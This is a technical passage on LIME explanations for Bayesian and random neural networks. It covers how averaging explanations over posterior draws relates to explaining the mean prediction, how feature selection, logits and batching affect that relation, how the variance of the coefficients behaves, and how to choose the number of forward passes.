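The left side is the explanation of the average prediction, and the right side is the average of the $T$ explanations. This derivation assumes nothing about the model or the posterior. It also works when the average is weighted, as in some ensembles. The LIME library doesn't penalise the intercept, which changes one entry of $I$ from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the argument.

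For the two-word review "clever, funny", with weights that halve for each deleted word and no penalty, $S$ gives

$$\beta_{\text{clever}}=\tfrac23y_{\text{both}}+\tfrac13y_{\text{clever}}-\tfrac23y_{\text{funny}}-\tfrac13y_{\text{neither}},$$
$$\beta_{\text{funny}}=\tfrac23y_{\text{both}}-\tfrac23y_{\text{clever}}+\tfrac13y_{\text{funny}}-\tfrac13y_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose three draws all output 0.90 for the full review, 0.30 for "funny" alone and 0.18 for the empty text, but give different outputs for "clever" alone.

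| Draw | Output for "clever" alone | Coefficient of "clever" | Coefficient of "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The coefficients in the last row are the averages of those in the three rows above. LIME returns the same coefficients when the user gives it the averaged output, 0.42.

Averaging the explanations therefore can't recover information lost by averaging the predictions. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.4 in half of the draws and −0.4 in the other half, both procedures give zero. Explaining the draws separately lets the user see the individual coefficients before they cancel, and it takes almost no extra computation. With shared draws, both procedures need the same forward passes, and separate explanations add only one multiplication by $S$ per draw.

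LIME's errors average in the same way. One reasonable standard for the coefficient of "funny" is how much the output falls when the user deletes only that word from the full review. In the three draws the output falls by 0.30, 0.48 and 0.66, so by that standard LIME's coefficients are too small by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18. For the averaged model, LIME's coefficient is too small by 0.12, the average of the three errors. Averaging would reduce the error only if LIME's coefficients were too large in some draws and too small in others.

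The separate explanations are meaningful only with shared draws. With fresh draws, the outputs in $y_t$ come from a different network for each perturbed input, so $Sy_t$ doesn't explain any single network. The identity still holds as arithmetic, so for fixed perturbed inputs, the expected value of $Sy$ is $S$ times the expected outputs, which is the explanation of the posterior mean prediction, even if LIME uses only one forward pass per perturbed input. A single explanation may still be far from that expected value because of noise.

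### Published results on linearity

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the limiting coefficients of tabular LIME are linear in the model. They conclude that this holds approximately for a finite number of perturbed inputs, up to sampling noise and ignoring the penalty. When they explained two radial basis functions (smooth bumps) and then their sum, the average coefficients added up as predicted.

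The ridge identity shows that neither qualification is necessary when LIME reuses the perturbed inputs. The sampling noise is then the same on both sides of the identity, and ridge regression is linear in the outputs for any penalty. The large-sample result is still useful for separate runs with different perturbed inputs.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) give a more general result in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their Lemma 1 states that if an explanation method is a linear operation on the model's output function and doesn't otherwise depend on the network's weights, the explanation of the mean prediction equals the mean of the explanations over the posterior. They note that this follows trivially from linearity.

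Their Theorem 1 shows that the equality holds for three methods:

- The gradient explanation, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature.
- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- LRP-0, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, for networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the features. It uses the weights to do so, but for these networks LRP-0 reduces to the gradient times the input.

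The theorem holds "almost everywhere" because a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Neither result is stated for LIME, but LIME meets the lemma's condition when the perturbed inputs, weights and penalty are fixed, because it evaluates the function at $N$ points and multiplies the results by $S$. LIME takes no derivatives, so it doesn't need the "almost everywhere" qualification.

Bykov and colleagues prefer averaging separate explanations to explaining the mean prediction directly, because the direct approach would require a gradient method to hold the weights and computations of every draw in memory at once. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it can easily explain the mean prediction through a posterior-mean wrapper. For LIME, the main benefit of explaining each draw separately is access to the individual explanations.

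The identity holds for the average but not for the variance. In the review example, the three draws disagree only on the input "clever" by itself, where their outputs have a variance of 0.0216. Running LIME on the variance gives "funny" a coefficient of −0.0144, because adding "funny" to "clever" removes the disagreement. The variance of the three draws' coefficients for "funny" is instead 0.0096. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) trace this mismatch to variance being a sum of products of pairs of outputs. They attribute the variance to pairs of features, using the covariance of the individual explanations.

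### How much a small error in the average matters

An average of $T$ draws only approximates the posterior mean prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg's robustness bound limits how far this error can move the explanation. For two models $f$ and $g$,

$$\lVert\beta^f-\beta^g\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt{d(9d+4p^2)}\,e^{1/2\nu^2}}{p-1}\,\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\beta^f$ and $\beta^g$ are the limiting coefficients and $\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between the models' outputs.

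Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as $\sqrt{0.75d}$. With that bandwidth, ten features and four bins, the square-root term is 39.2 and the exponential term is 1.07, so the factor is about 14. The LIME documentation gives the default as $0.75\sqrt d$, which makes the factor 14.3.

This bound is valid but loose. If the outputs of two draws differ by up to 0.3, it allows their coefficient vectors to be 4.2 apart. This is of little use when the outputs are probabilities, because every coefficient then lies between −1 and 1.

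The distance between the two explanations is at most about $2.3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. This is tighter than the published bound. Under the proximity weights, the binary features are independent and each equals 1 with probability about 0.26, so each has a variance of about 0.19. A feature's limiting coefficient is its covariance with the output divided by that variance. Because the features are uncorrelated, 0.19 times the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients can't exceed the variance of the difference in outputs, which is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The distance is therefore at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about $2.3\varepsilon$. The published bound also covers the intercept, but including it here would raise the factor only to about 3.7.

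If the average of the draws is within 0.02 of the posterior mean everywhere, the published bound allows an error of 0.28 in the coefficient vector, and the tighter bound allows about 0.05. Both bounds are hard to apply because users rarely know the largest error over all inputs.

Both bounds assume that LIME keeps every feature. With feature selection, an arbitrarily small change in the outputs can replace one feature with another.

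### Feature selection in the LIME library

The LIME library first selects features and then fits a ridge regression with a penalty of 1 to the selected ones. The regression is linear in the outputs, but the feature selection is not, because the outputs determine which features remain.

The default selection method, "auto", depends on how many features the user wants. For six or fewer, it uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits a ridge regression with a small penalty to all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the documentation for the R version, describes the same rule. The Lasso is available but isn't the default.

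| Type of data | Default limit on features | When the default keeps every feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 10 | The table has at most 10 columns |
| Text | 10 | The text has at most 10 different words |
| Images | 100,000 | In practice, always |

The identity therefore holds under the default feature selection for images and small tables, but generally not for text. It may still hold if LIME happens to select the same features for every draw and for their average.

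The review example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the user wants only one word. All three selection methods choose "clever" for draws 1 and 2, with coefficients of 0.54 and 0.48, and "funny" for draw 3, with a coefficient of 0.48. (These figures leave out the ridge penalty.) The average of the three explanations is 0.34 for "clever" and 0.16 for "funny". But if the user averages the predictions first, LIME selects only "clever", with a coefficient of 0.48. Averaging the explanations gives two words instead of one and understates the effect of both, because LIME counts an omitted word as zero.

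The simplest solution is to set `feature_selection="none"`, average the full explanations, and shorten the list only for display. If a text has too many words for that, the user can select features once, from the averaged predictions, and fit those features for every draw. With the features fixed, the ridge identity applies again.

With Lasso coefficients, the explanation of the average prediction would not always equal the average of the explanations, even without a limit on the number of features, because Lasso can drop a feature from the explanations of draws where its effect is small. Lasso's unstable feature selection adds a further difference if the draws have different perturbed inputs.

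### Explaining each draw in a separate run

If the user runs LIME separately for each draw, each run normally chooses its own perturbed inputs, so $S$ differs between runs. Without feature selection, this adds noise but no bias. Because each run samples from the same distribution, the expected explanation of the average prediction equals the average of the expected explanations for any number of perturbed inputs. The sampling errors of separate runs also partly cancel when the explanations are averaged.

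This argument fails if the perturbed inputs depend on the model's outputs, as in S-LIME and LIME-LLM. It also fails if the penalty depends on the outputs, for example because the user chooses it by cross-validation separately for each draw.

Images present a further problem because LIME divides them into patches, which may differ between runs. The library picks a random seed for this step unless the user supplies one. Patch 7 might then cover different areas in two explanations, and averaging its coefficients would be meaningless. Seeding the explainer object isn't enough if the user calls it repeatedly, because each call continues the random sequence from where the last one stopped.

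The explained class can also change between draws. With the `top_labels` option, LIME explains the classes the model ranks as most probable. If one draw predicts "cat" and another "dog", averaging the explanations of their top classes mixes evidence for two different answers. The image explainer explains the top five classes by default, so a class may have an explanation for some draws and none for others. Choosing the class once and using it for every draw avoids both problems.

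All of these problems disappear if the user explains every draw in one run. The library normally expects one column of outputs per class, and fits each class's surrogate to its own column using the same perturbed inputs. A wrapper can use those columns for draws instead:

```
draws = T sets of weights, sampled once

function all_draws(inputs):
    for each w in draws:
        column = model(inputs, w)    # probability of the chosen class
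    return the T columns, plus their average
```

The user then asks for explanations of all $T+1$ "classes", with `top_labels` and feature selection switched off. The last explanation should equal the average of the others, apart from rounding, so comparing them is a way to test the code.

### Absolute values, rescaling and rankings

Users often take the absolute values of coefficients before averaging them, to turn signed effects into measures of importance. For a feature with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4 in two draws, the mean absolute value is 0.4, but the coefficient for the average prediction is zero. The mean absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, and the gap grows as the signs become more mixed across draws. It may be useful, but it measures the feature's importance to individual draws rather than to their average. In one illustration, Bykov and colleagues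 average absolute gradients within clusters of draws, which their theorem does not cover.

Rescaling each explanation separately can change which feature comes first. Suppose two draws give features A and B these coefficients:

| | A | B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Draw 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.205 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

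The rescaled columns divide each draw's coefficients by the larger of the two. B has the larger effect on the average prediction, but A ranks first after rescaling. This happens because rescaling gives the first draw as much influence as the second, even though the first hardly responds to either feature.

Dividing every coefficient by the same number, such as 0.40, would preserve the order and the identity. Bykov and colleagues rescale each map of relevant pixels separately for display, but in one of their methods of combining maps, they divide all the sampled maps by a shared maximum.

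Rankings lose even more information. Suppose three features have coefficients of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 in one draw and 0, 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The third feature ranks second in both draws but first in the average, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Counting how often each feature ranks first would miss it. A user who wants a ranking for the average prediction should average the signed coefficients before ranking them.

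### Trees and logistic surrogates

The ridge identity also fails for many other surrogates. A decision tree uses the outputs to choose its splits, much as feature selection uses them to choose features. In the review example, a one-split tree would split on "clever" for draws 1 and 2 and on "funny" for draw 3, whereas a tree fitted to the average would split only on "clever". If the user fixed the splits in advance, each leaf's value would be a weighted average of the outputs, and the identity would hold.

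The LIME library accepts other surrogates only if they provide coefficients, which excludes ordinary trees. But the ordinal_xai package, which explains models that predict ordered categories, offers decision trees and logistic regression. Shrestha and colleagues use splines, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use neural trees. These surrogates also fit their bends or splits to the outputs, so they are not linear in the outputs either.

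Logistic regression is easier to overlook because it does produce a list of coefficients. ELI5, an explanation library with its own version of LIME, explains probabilistic classifiers by fitting a second classifier with cross-entropy loss instead of a regression on the probabilities. By default, its coefficients are therefore not linear in the model's outputs. Averaging a coefficient over draws can even give it the opposite sign from the one found by explaining the average prediction, as the logit example below shows.

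### Hard labels

Some classifiers return only a label, which the user can code as 1 or 0. LIME is linear in these numbers too, so the identity still holds, but the average prediction is the share of draws that predict the class. This share is neither the mean probability nor the label that the averaged model would give.

Suppose the probability of a class for one input is 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40 in three draws. Deleting one word changes it to 0.45 in all three. A draw votes for the class if its probability is above 0.5. If LIME is fitted to only these two inputs, with no penalty, the word's coefficient is the output with the word minus the output without it.

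| What LIME explains | Word deleted | Word present | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Share of votes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Label from the mean probability | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three coefficients is correct for its own target function. The average of the draws' label explanations matches the coefficient in the second row, but a user who averages the probabilities and then converts the result to a label gets the coefficient in the third. Classifiers that return probabilities, as the LIME library's documentation requires, avoid this problem.

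### Averaging logits or probabilities

A classifier's raw score is called a logit. For two classes, the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. LIME can reasonably be used to explain either the probability or the logit. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and a linear surrogate may fit them better than probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1. But the choice between probabilities and logits affects what the average means.

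Suppose all three draws give a probability of 0.5 when a feature is removed, and logits of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 when it is present. LIME again compares only two inputs.

| | Logit with the feature | Change in logit | Probability with the feature | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 4 | +4 | 0.98 | +0.48 |
| Draw 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Draw 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
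| Average | 0.33 | +0.33 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The feature raises the mean logit but lowers the mean probability. The ridge identity holds in both columns because each average change is the coefficient LIME would give for that average. The contradiction arises only if the user averages one quantity and treats the result as an explanation of the other.

Draw 1 dominates the mean logit because its probability is close to 1. If that probability were 0.998 instead of 0.982, its logit would be about 6.2 and the mean logit would rise from 0.33 to 1.07, but the mean probability would rise by only about 0.005.

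The two approaches conflict here even when both use an unpenalised logistic surrogate. Fitting the surrogate to each draw separately gives coefficients of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, which average 0.33, so the user would conclude that the feature supports the class. Fitting it to the mean probability of 0.449 gives a coefficient of −0.20, the logit of 0.449, so the user would conclude that the feature opposes the class.

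Such a reversal can happen only if adding the feature raises the logit in some draws and lowers it in others. If it raises the logit in every draw, it also raises every probability, so both averages go up. The size of the effect can still differ, but not by much when all the probabilities are between about 0.3 and 0.7, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nearly linear in that range.

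The usual practice is to average probabilities, so LIME should receive the mean probability if the aim is to explain the prediction the user sees. In the example, the mean logit of 0.33 corresponds to a probability of 0.58, so a classifier that averaged logits would predict the other class.

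## How much instability does a random output add, and how many passes are enough?

The instability and the number of passes needed depend on whether different perturbed inputs get different random draws. If they do, most of the noise averages out when LIME fits its surrogate, and one forward pass per perturbed input is often enough. If all the perturbed inputs share the same draws, the noise doesn't average out across inputs, and only more draws can reduce it. Either case can occur with the same network, depending on how the software runs it.

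### Two classifiers with the same noise

Suppose LIME explains the effect of one word on two Bayesian text classifiers, each with only two equally likely posterior draws.

| | Output with the word | Output without it | Word's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, draw A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Classifier 1, draw B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Classifier 2, draw A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Classifier 2, draw B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

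Both classifiers output 0.6 on average with the word and 0.4 without it, so the coefficient for the posterior mean prediction is 0.2. Each classifier's output has a standard deviation of 0.1 with or without the word.

If all the perturbed inputs share a single draw, LIME gives the word a coefficient of either 0.4 or 0 for classifier 1, even with a million perturbed inputs. For classifier 2 the coefficient is always 0.2. If each perturbed input gets a fresh draw, it receives one of its two possible outputs at random, and the coefficient is close to 0.2 for both classifiers, with an error of about 0.006 at 1,000 perturbed inputs.

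The instability of an explanation therefore depends on the spread of the outputs at each input and, when the inputs share draws, on how their outputs vary together. In classifier 2, changing the draw moves both outputs by the same amount, which leaves the coefficient unchanged.

### The variance of the coefficients

The ridge explanation is $Sy$, and multiplying a random vector by the fixed matrix $S$ turns its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $S\Sigma S^\top$. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the outputs of a single random draw at the $N$ perturbed inputs, with the variances $\sigma_i^2$ on its diagonal. For fixed perturbed inputs and an average of $T$ passes,

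$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta)=S\,\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}\right)S^\top\quad\text{(fresh draws)},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta)=\frac1T\,S\,C\,S^\top\quad\text{(shared draws)}.$$

With fresh draws, the outputs at different perturbed inputs are independent, so $C$ is diagonal. With shared draws, $SCS^\top$ is the covariance of the individual draws' explanations. Adding perturbed inputs makes each of those explanations more precise but doesn't remove the differences between draws.

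The fresh-draw formula simplifies when each feature is present in a random half of the $N$ perturbed inputs, all the weights are equal, the output noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere and the penalty is negligible. Each coefficient is then close to the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it. With $T$ passes per input, each mean covers $N/2$ inputs and has a variance of $2\sigma^2/(NT)$, so the coefficient has a variance of $4\sigma^2/(NT)$. With shared draws, the variance is about $\tau^2/T$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the coefficient across posterior draws.

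The table shows the resulting standard deviation between runs for $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$.

| Perturbed inputs | Passes per input | Fresh draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0063 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

For a given $\sigma$, the coefficient's spread $\tau$ can be anything from zero, as in classifier 2, to $2\sigma$, as in classifier 1.

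LIME's image explainer is close to this balanced case because it keeps each patch with probability one half. It uses 1,000 perturbed images by default, and its proximity weights raise the fresh-draw error by about 7% for an image with 20 patches. The tabular explainer uses 5,000 perturbed inputs, and each feature stays in its original bin in about a quarter of them, which gives a fresh-draw error of about 0.003.

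### LIME's own sampling error

These formulas leave out the variation that comes from LIME's random choice of perturbed inputs. A linear surrogate misses the model's output by a different amount at each perturbed input, and in the balanced case these misses act much like output noise. If $r$ is their typical (root mean square) size for the posterior mean prediction, the total variance is approximately

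$$\frac4N\left(r^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\right)\quad\text{(fresh draws)},\qquad \frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{4r^2}{N}\quad\text{(shared draws)}.$$

Suppose $r$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1. With 1,000 perturbed inputs and fresh draws, the total error is 0.0089 for one pass per input, 0.0066 for ten and 0.0064 for a hundred. Going from ten passes to a hundred barely reduces the error, because the sampling error of 0.0063 remains however many passes the user averages.

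### Which case does real code produce?

According to the documentation page *Dropout*, the standard dropout layer in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, zeroes individual elements of the input tensor at random on each forward call, and the tensor can have any shape. A batch has one row per perturbed input, so each perturbed input gets its own fresh mask even if a single call covers them all.

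A Bayesian network may instead sample one set of weights per call and apply it to the whole batch, so the result depends on how LIME groups its queries. LIME's text explainer passes all the perturbed texts to the model in one call. The tabular explainer does the same with its rows, as a copy of its code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular* shows. The image explainer uses batches of 10, so it makes 100 calls for the default 1,000 images.

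Such a network gives shared draws for text and tables but a mixture for images, where the ten images in a batch share draws and different batches don't. For batches of $B$ images in the balanced case, the output randomness contributes a variance of about

$$\frac{4\sigma^2+(B-1)\tau^2}{NT}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $\tau=0.05$ and one pass, the error is 0.008 at the default batch size and 0.05 if one batch holds all 1,000 images. Raising `batch_size` to save time can therefore increase the error about sixfold. A wrapper that splits a large set of texts into smaller batches to save memory reduces the error.

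A quick test is to put the same input into a batch twice. If the two outputs differ, the network draws separately for each row. If they match but change on the next call, it draws once per call.

When the user asks LIME to explain the most probable classes, LIME chooses them from its single query of the original input, so adding perturbed inputs doesn't make the choice more reliable, even with fresh draws. Suppose two classes have mean probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. One pass ranks the wrong class first about 42% of the time, and an average of 100 passes does so about 2% of the time. The user can make this error less likely by averaging many passes on the original input alone and then telling LIME which class to explain.

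### More perturbed inputs or more passes?

Suppose the user can run at most 100,000 forward passes and has to divide them between perturbed inputs and repeated passes. The table uses the total-variance formulas with $r=\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$.

| Passes per input | Perturbed inputs | Total error, fresh draws | Total error, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0021 | 0.016 |
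| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

For a fixed total number of passes, it is best to run one pass per perturbed input if each pass uses a fresh random draw. A new input helps average out both the output noise and the surrogate's fitting error, while a repeated pass on the same input reduces only the noise. If the surrogate fitted the model perfectly, every way of dividing the passes between new inputs and repeats would be equally good.

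With shared draws, reducing the error requires increasing both the number of draws and the number of perturbed samples. For a budget of $Q$ passes, the error is smallest at $T=(\tau/2r)\sqrt Q$, or about 79 draws here. The error falls only with the fourth root of the budget, so halving it takes 16 times as many passes. Fresh draws therefore need far fewer passes for the same error, unless the user also wants to explain each draw separately.

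The way passes are divided among inputs also affects feature rankings. Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.11 and 0.10, and the errors in LIME's estimates are independent and roughly normal. With 1,000 perturbed inputs and one fresh pass each, LIME ranks the two features in the wrong order in about 21% of runs. Averaging ten passes per input reduces this to 14%. Using the same 10,000 passes on 10,000 perturbed inputs, one pass each, reduces it to 0.6%.

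Repeated passes make sense if creating perturbed inputs takes a lot of compute, as in LIME-LLM, where a language model writes them. If creating one takes as much compute as $c$ forward passes, the best number of fresh passes per input is $(\sigma/r)\sqrt c$. With $\sigma=r$ and $c=100$, that is ten.

LIME already repeats its queries for short texts. A text with five different words has only 32 versions, so the default of 5,000 perturbed texts includes most of them many times. Each repeat is another pass with fresh noise, and caching the output for each distinct text would lose this benefit.

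To choose $T$, the user needs rough estimates of $\sigma$ and $\tau$. The user can estimate $\sigma^2$ by running the model twice on each perturbed input and taking half the mean squared difference between the two outputs. Explaining about 20 draws separately gives an estimate of $\tau$ for each coefficient. With the example values, an error of 0.01 from the random output alone requires 25 shared draws, or 400 fresh passes in total across all the perturbed inputs.

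### Why simulation experts repeat their runs

Researchers who fit surrogates to random simulators, such as epidemic models, often run the simulator several times on the same input. In *Large-scale local surrogate modeling of stochastic simulation experiments*, Cole, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2021) ran an epidemic model on 10,000 distinct inputs, between 1 and 20 times each.

Part of the reason is computational. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method whose standard version takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. When runs repeat the same inputs, some methods can make the time depend on the number of distinct inputs instead. LIME's ridge regression takes time roughly proportional to the number of perturbed inputs, so it would gain little from this.

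Repeated runs also help to separate signal from noise. In LIME, a gap between a single output and the surrogate could come from either noise or a poor fit. But a few repeats are enough to estimate the average noise.

Cole and colleagues also warn that a surrogate fitted to a small neighbourhood can fit noise rather than signal. LIME has the same problem with a narrow kernel. If 50 of 1,000 perturbed inputs share nearly all the weight equally, the fresh-draw error at $\sigma=0.1$ is about 0.028 instead of 0.006.

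Repetition is more valuable in optimisation than in LIME. Optimisation searches for the input with the lowest output, so a single lucky run can make a poor input seem the best. LIME's coefficients depend on averages over many inputs, so one lucky output has little effect on them. Anahideh, Rosenberger and Chen (2019), in *High-dimensional Black-box Optimization Under Uncertainty*, developed an optimisation method that repeats only promising inputs and adapts to the noise level. It was competitive with a method that used no repetition when noise was low, and with one that used a fixed number of repeats when noise was high. They found repetition useful for highly complex functions, even with surrogates that smooth out noise.

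### Choosing the queries in advance

The user can also reduce the error by choosing better perturbed inputs. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) does this to save energy, using optimal experimental design. It chooses inputs that minimise the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible values for all the coefficients together. For constant noise and no penalty, this matrix is proportional to the fresh-draw covariance above.

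With one numerical feature, the best design has only two query points, at equal distances on either side of the original input. In the theory, which allows for random errors, the design would include repeated queries at those points. Stadler and colleagues assume a deterministic model, for which repeats are useless, so they add small random shifts to the points instead. If the model is random and each query uses a fresh draw, exact repeats would be informative. The shifts could still help if the model's output changes sharply over short distances.

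The method was tested on a fifth-degree polynomial with one feature, using 10 queries per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 points. Its average squared error, weighted by proximity, was lower than LIME's at 10 of the 11 points. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to 21%. This is a very small test, and the method's advantage may differ with many features.

For images, balancing the perturbed set helps little at the default settings, because random selection already leaves it nearly balanced. With 20 patches, equal weights and no penalty, a perfectly balanced set of 1,000 images would reduce the noise variance by only about 2% compared with a random set of the same size. With 40 images, the reduction would be more than half. No choice of perturbed inputs can remove the disagreement between shared draws.

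Designed queries can also hide an error. If LIME uses almost the same inputs in every run, the surrogate misfits the model in almost the same way each time. The explanation is then more stable, but the misfit may still bias the coefficients.

### Noise that varies between inputs

The amount of noise usually varies between perturbed inputs. For example, the same spread in logits produces a larger spread in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

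The fresh-draw formula allows for noise that varies between inputs. In the balanced case, only the average variance matters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 for half the perturbed inputs and 0.14 for the other half, the average variance is 0.01, and the coefficient error is 0.0063, the same as with a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. With unequal proximity weights, noise near the original input matters more, because an input's contribution to the coefficient's variance grows with the square of its weight.

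Statisticians often handle uneven noise by giving noisy observations less weight. In LIME, this would change what the explanation describes, because the proximity weights define which inputs count as local. Unless the surrogate fits perfectly, different weights give different coefficients, even with unlimited data. The reweighted explanation would mostly describe the inputs on which the model's draws agree.

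It is safer to run more passes on the noisy inputs and keep the weights unchanged. With fresh draws and equal weights, the best number of passes for each input is proportional to its noise. In the example, a user with an average of four passes per input would run one on each quiet input and seven on each noisy one. This reduces the noise variance by 36% compared with running four on every input. Cole and colleagues cite earlier work that also recommends repeating runs in noisy regions. This isn't possible with shared draws, because every draw has to run on every perturbed input.

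### Experiments on random models

Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, measured the two sources of variation separately. They trained an ensemble of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and explained a prediction for one image. They first ran LIME 100 times using the ensemble's average prediction, with new perturbed images each time. They then ran it 100 times with the same perturbed images, taking each prediction from a randomly chosen member of the ensemble.

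The coefficients varied in both experiments, but the most and least important patches were the same. The second experiment used fresh draws with one pass per input.

Schulz and colleagues also combined both sources of variation and compared the patch rankings from many explanations. The rankings agreed more when each explanation used more perturbed images. Generating more explanations only made the estimate of that agreement more precise. Both results fit the fresh-draw formula, in which the variance of each explanation falls as $N$ grows.

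Peltola used shared draws, fitting a separate surrogate to each of 100 dropout draws on 1,000 perturbed images of handwritten digits. This split is close to the best one in the budget example, but the formulas apply only roughly because the surrogates were logistic regressions with a Lasso-type penalty. Peltola reports results for only this combination, and Schulz and colleagues did not vary the number of passes per perturbed input, so neither study tests the trade-off between $N$ and $T$.

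### What a fixed seed does

LIME's `random_state` setting doesn't control the model's own random numbers, which need a separate seed. If the user fixes both seeds and changes nothing else, repeated runs should give the same explanation. This helps with debugging and lets others reproduce a result. It also helps when comparing two settings, such as kernel widths, because both can use the same perturbed inputs and model outputs.

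Fixing the seed repeats the same error in every run, so it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. With one shared draw and $\tau=0.05$, a coefficient is typically about 0.05 away from its value for the posterior mean prediction. The user has to try several seeds to see how large the error might be.

Setting the seed in the wrong place can increase the error. If the wrapper resets the seed before each of its $T$ passes, all the passes are identical and their average is the same as a single pass.

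Resetting the seed once per call is a less obvious mistake. With PyTorch's dropout layer and batches of 10 images, every batch then reuses the same ten sets of masks, so the 1,000 perturbed images share ten thinned networks instead of having one each. For $\sigma=0.1$, $\tau=0.05$ and one pass, the typical error rises from 0.006 to 0.017, even though the explanation is the same in every run.

The wrapper can also set seeds deliberately so that all the perturbed inputs share the same draws. If the network samples its weights once per call, the wrapper can use seed 1 for the first pass of every call, seed 2 for the second, and so on. This works for any batch size. If dropout masks differ between rows, it works only if the wrapper runs one input at a time. Storing $T$ sets of masks and applying each to the whole batch is faster.

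## Which model does an explanation of the posterior mean describe?

With enough passes through a posterior-mean wrapper, LIME explains the posterior mean prediction, which is almost deterministic. The explanation is faithful to a deployed system only if that system also bases its decisions on that mean, and many systems don't. A network trained with dropout usually predicts with dropout off, an ensemble may take a majority vote, and software that runs a Bayesian neural network once per query uses a single posterior draw. A feature can have a different effect in each of these systems, even if the posterior is the same.

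### Mean weights and mean predictions

Suppose a model outputs $\operatorname{sigmoid}(wx)$, where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The weight $w$ is 0 or 8 with equal chance, and adding a feature to the input changes $x$ from 0 to 1. Without the feature, the output is 0.5 for both weights. With the feature, the output is 0.5 if $w=0$ and almost 1 if $w=8$, so the mean prediction rises by 0.25. A model with the mean weight, 4, outputs 0.98 with the feature, a rise of 0.48.

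Dropout can produce this situation. If an input has a weight of 4 and the dropout rate is one half, PyTorch's dropout layer sets the input to zero on half of the passes and doubles it on the rest, which has the same effect as a weight of 0 or 8. With dropout off, the weight is 4.

The two effects can have opposite signs. The table adds a second posterior, whose three equally likely weights give the same logits as the earlier example of averaging logits. LIME again compares only two inputs, so each entry is the feature's coefficient.

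| What LIME explains | Weight is 0 or 8 | Weight is 4, −1.5 or −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean prediction | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Network with the mean weight | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| One posterior draw | 0 or +0.50 | +0.48 or −0.32 |

For a single weight with mean $\bar w$ and a small variance, the gap between the two functions is roughly

$$\mathbb E[f_w(x)]-f_{\bar w}(x)\approx\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 f_w(x)}{\partial w^2}\bigg|_{w=\bar w}\operatorname{Var}(w).$$

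The gap is zero if the output is linear in the weight, and small if the draws are close together. If $w$ were 3.5 or 4.5 instead of 0 or 8, the mean prediction would rise by 0.480 and the mean-weight network's output by 0.482.

Averaging weights can also fail when all the draws compute the same function. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU units might have input weights of 1 and −1 in one draw and −1 and 1 in another. Both draws output $|x|$, so the mean prediction is also $|x|$. But both mean weights are zero, so the mean-weight network outputs zero for every input. An approximate posterior centred on one trained network rarely includes draws whose units are swapped like this, but independently trained networks can easily differ in this way.

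A user can measure how much the choice matters for a particular input. Ridge LIME is linear in the outputs, so when both explanations use the same perturbed inputs, the difference between them is the explanation of the difference between the two functions. Computing it takes one extra forward pass per perturbed input, with dropout off.

### Majority votes

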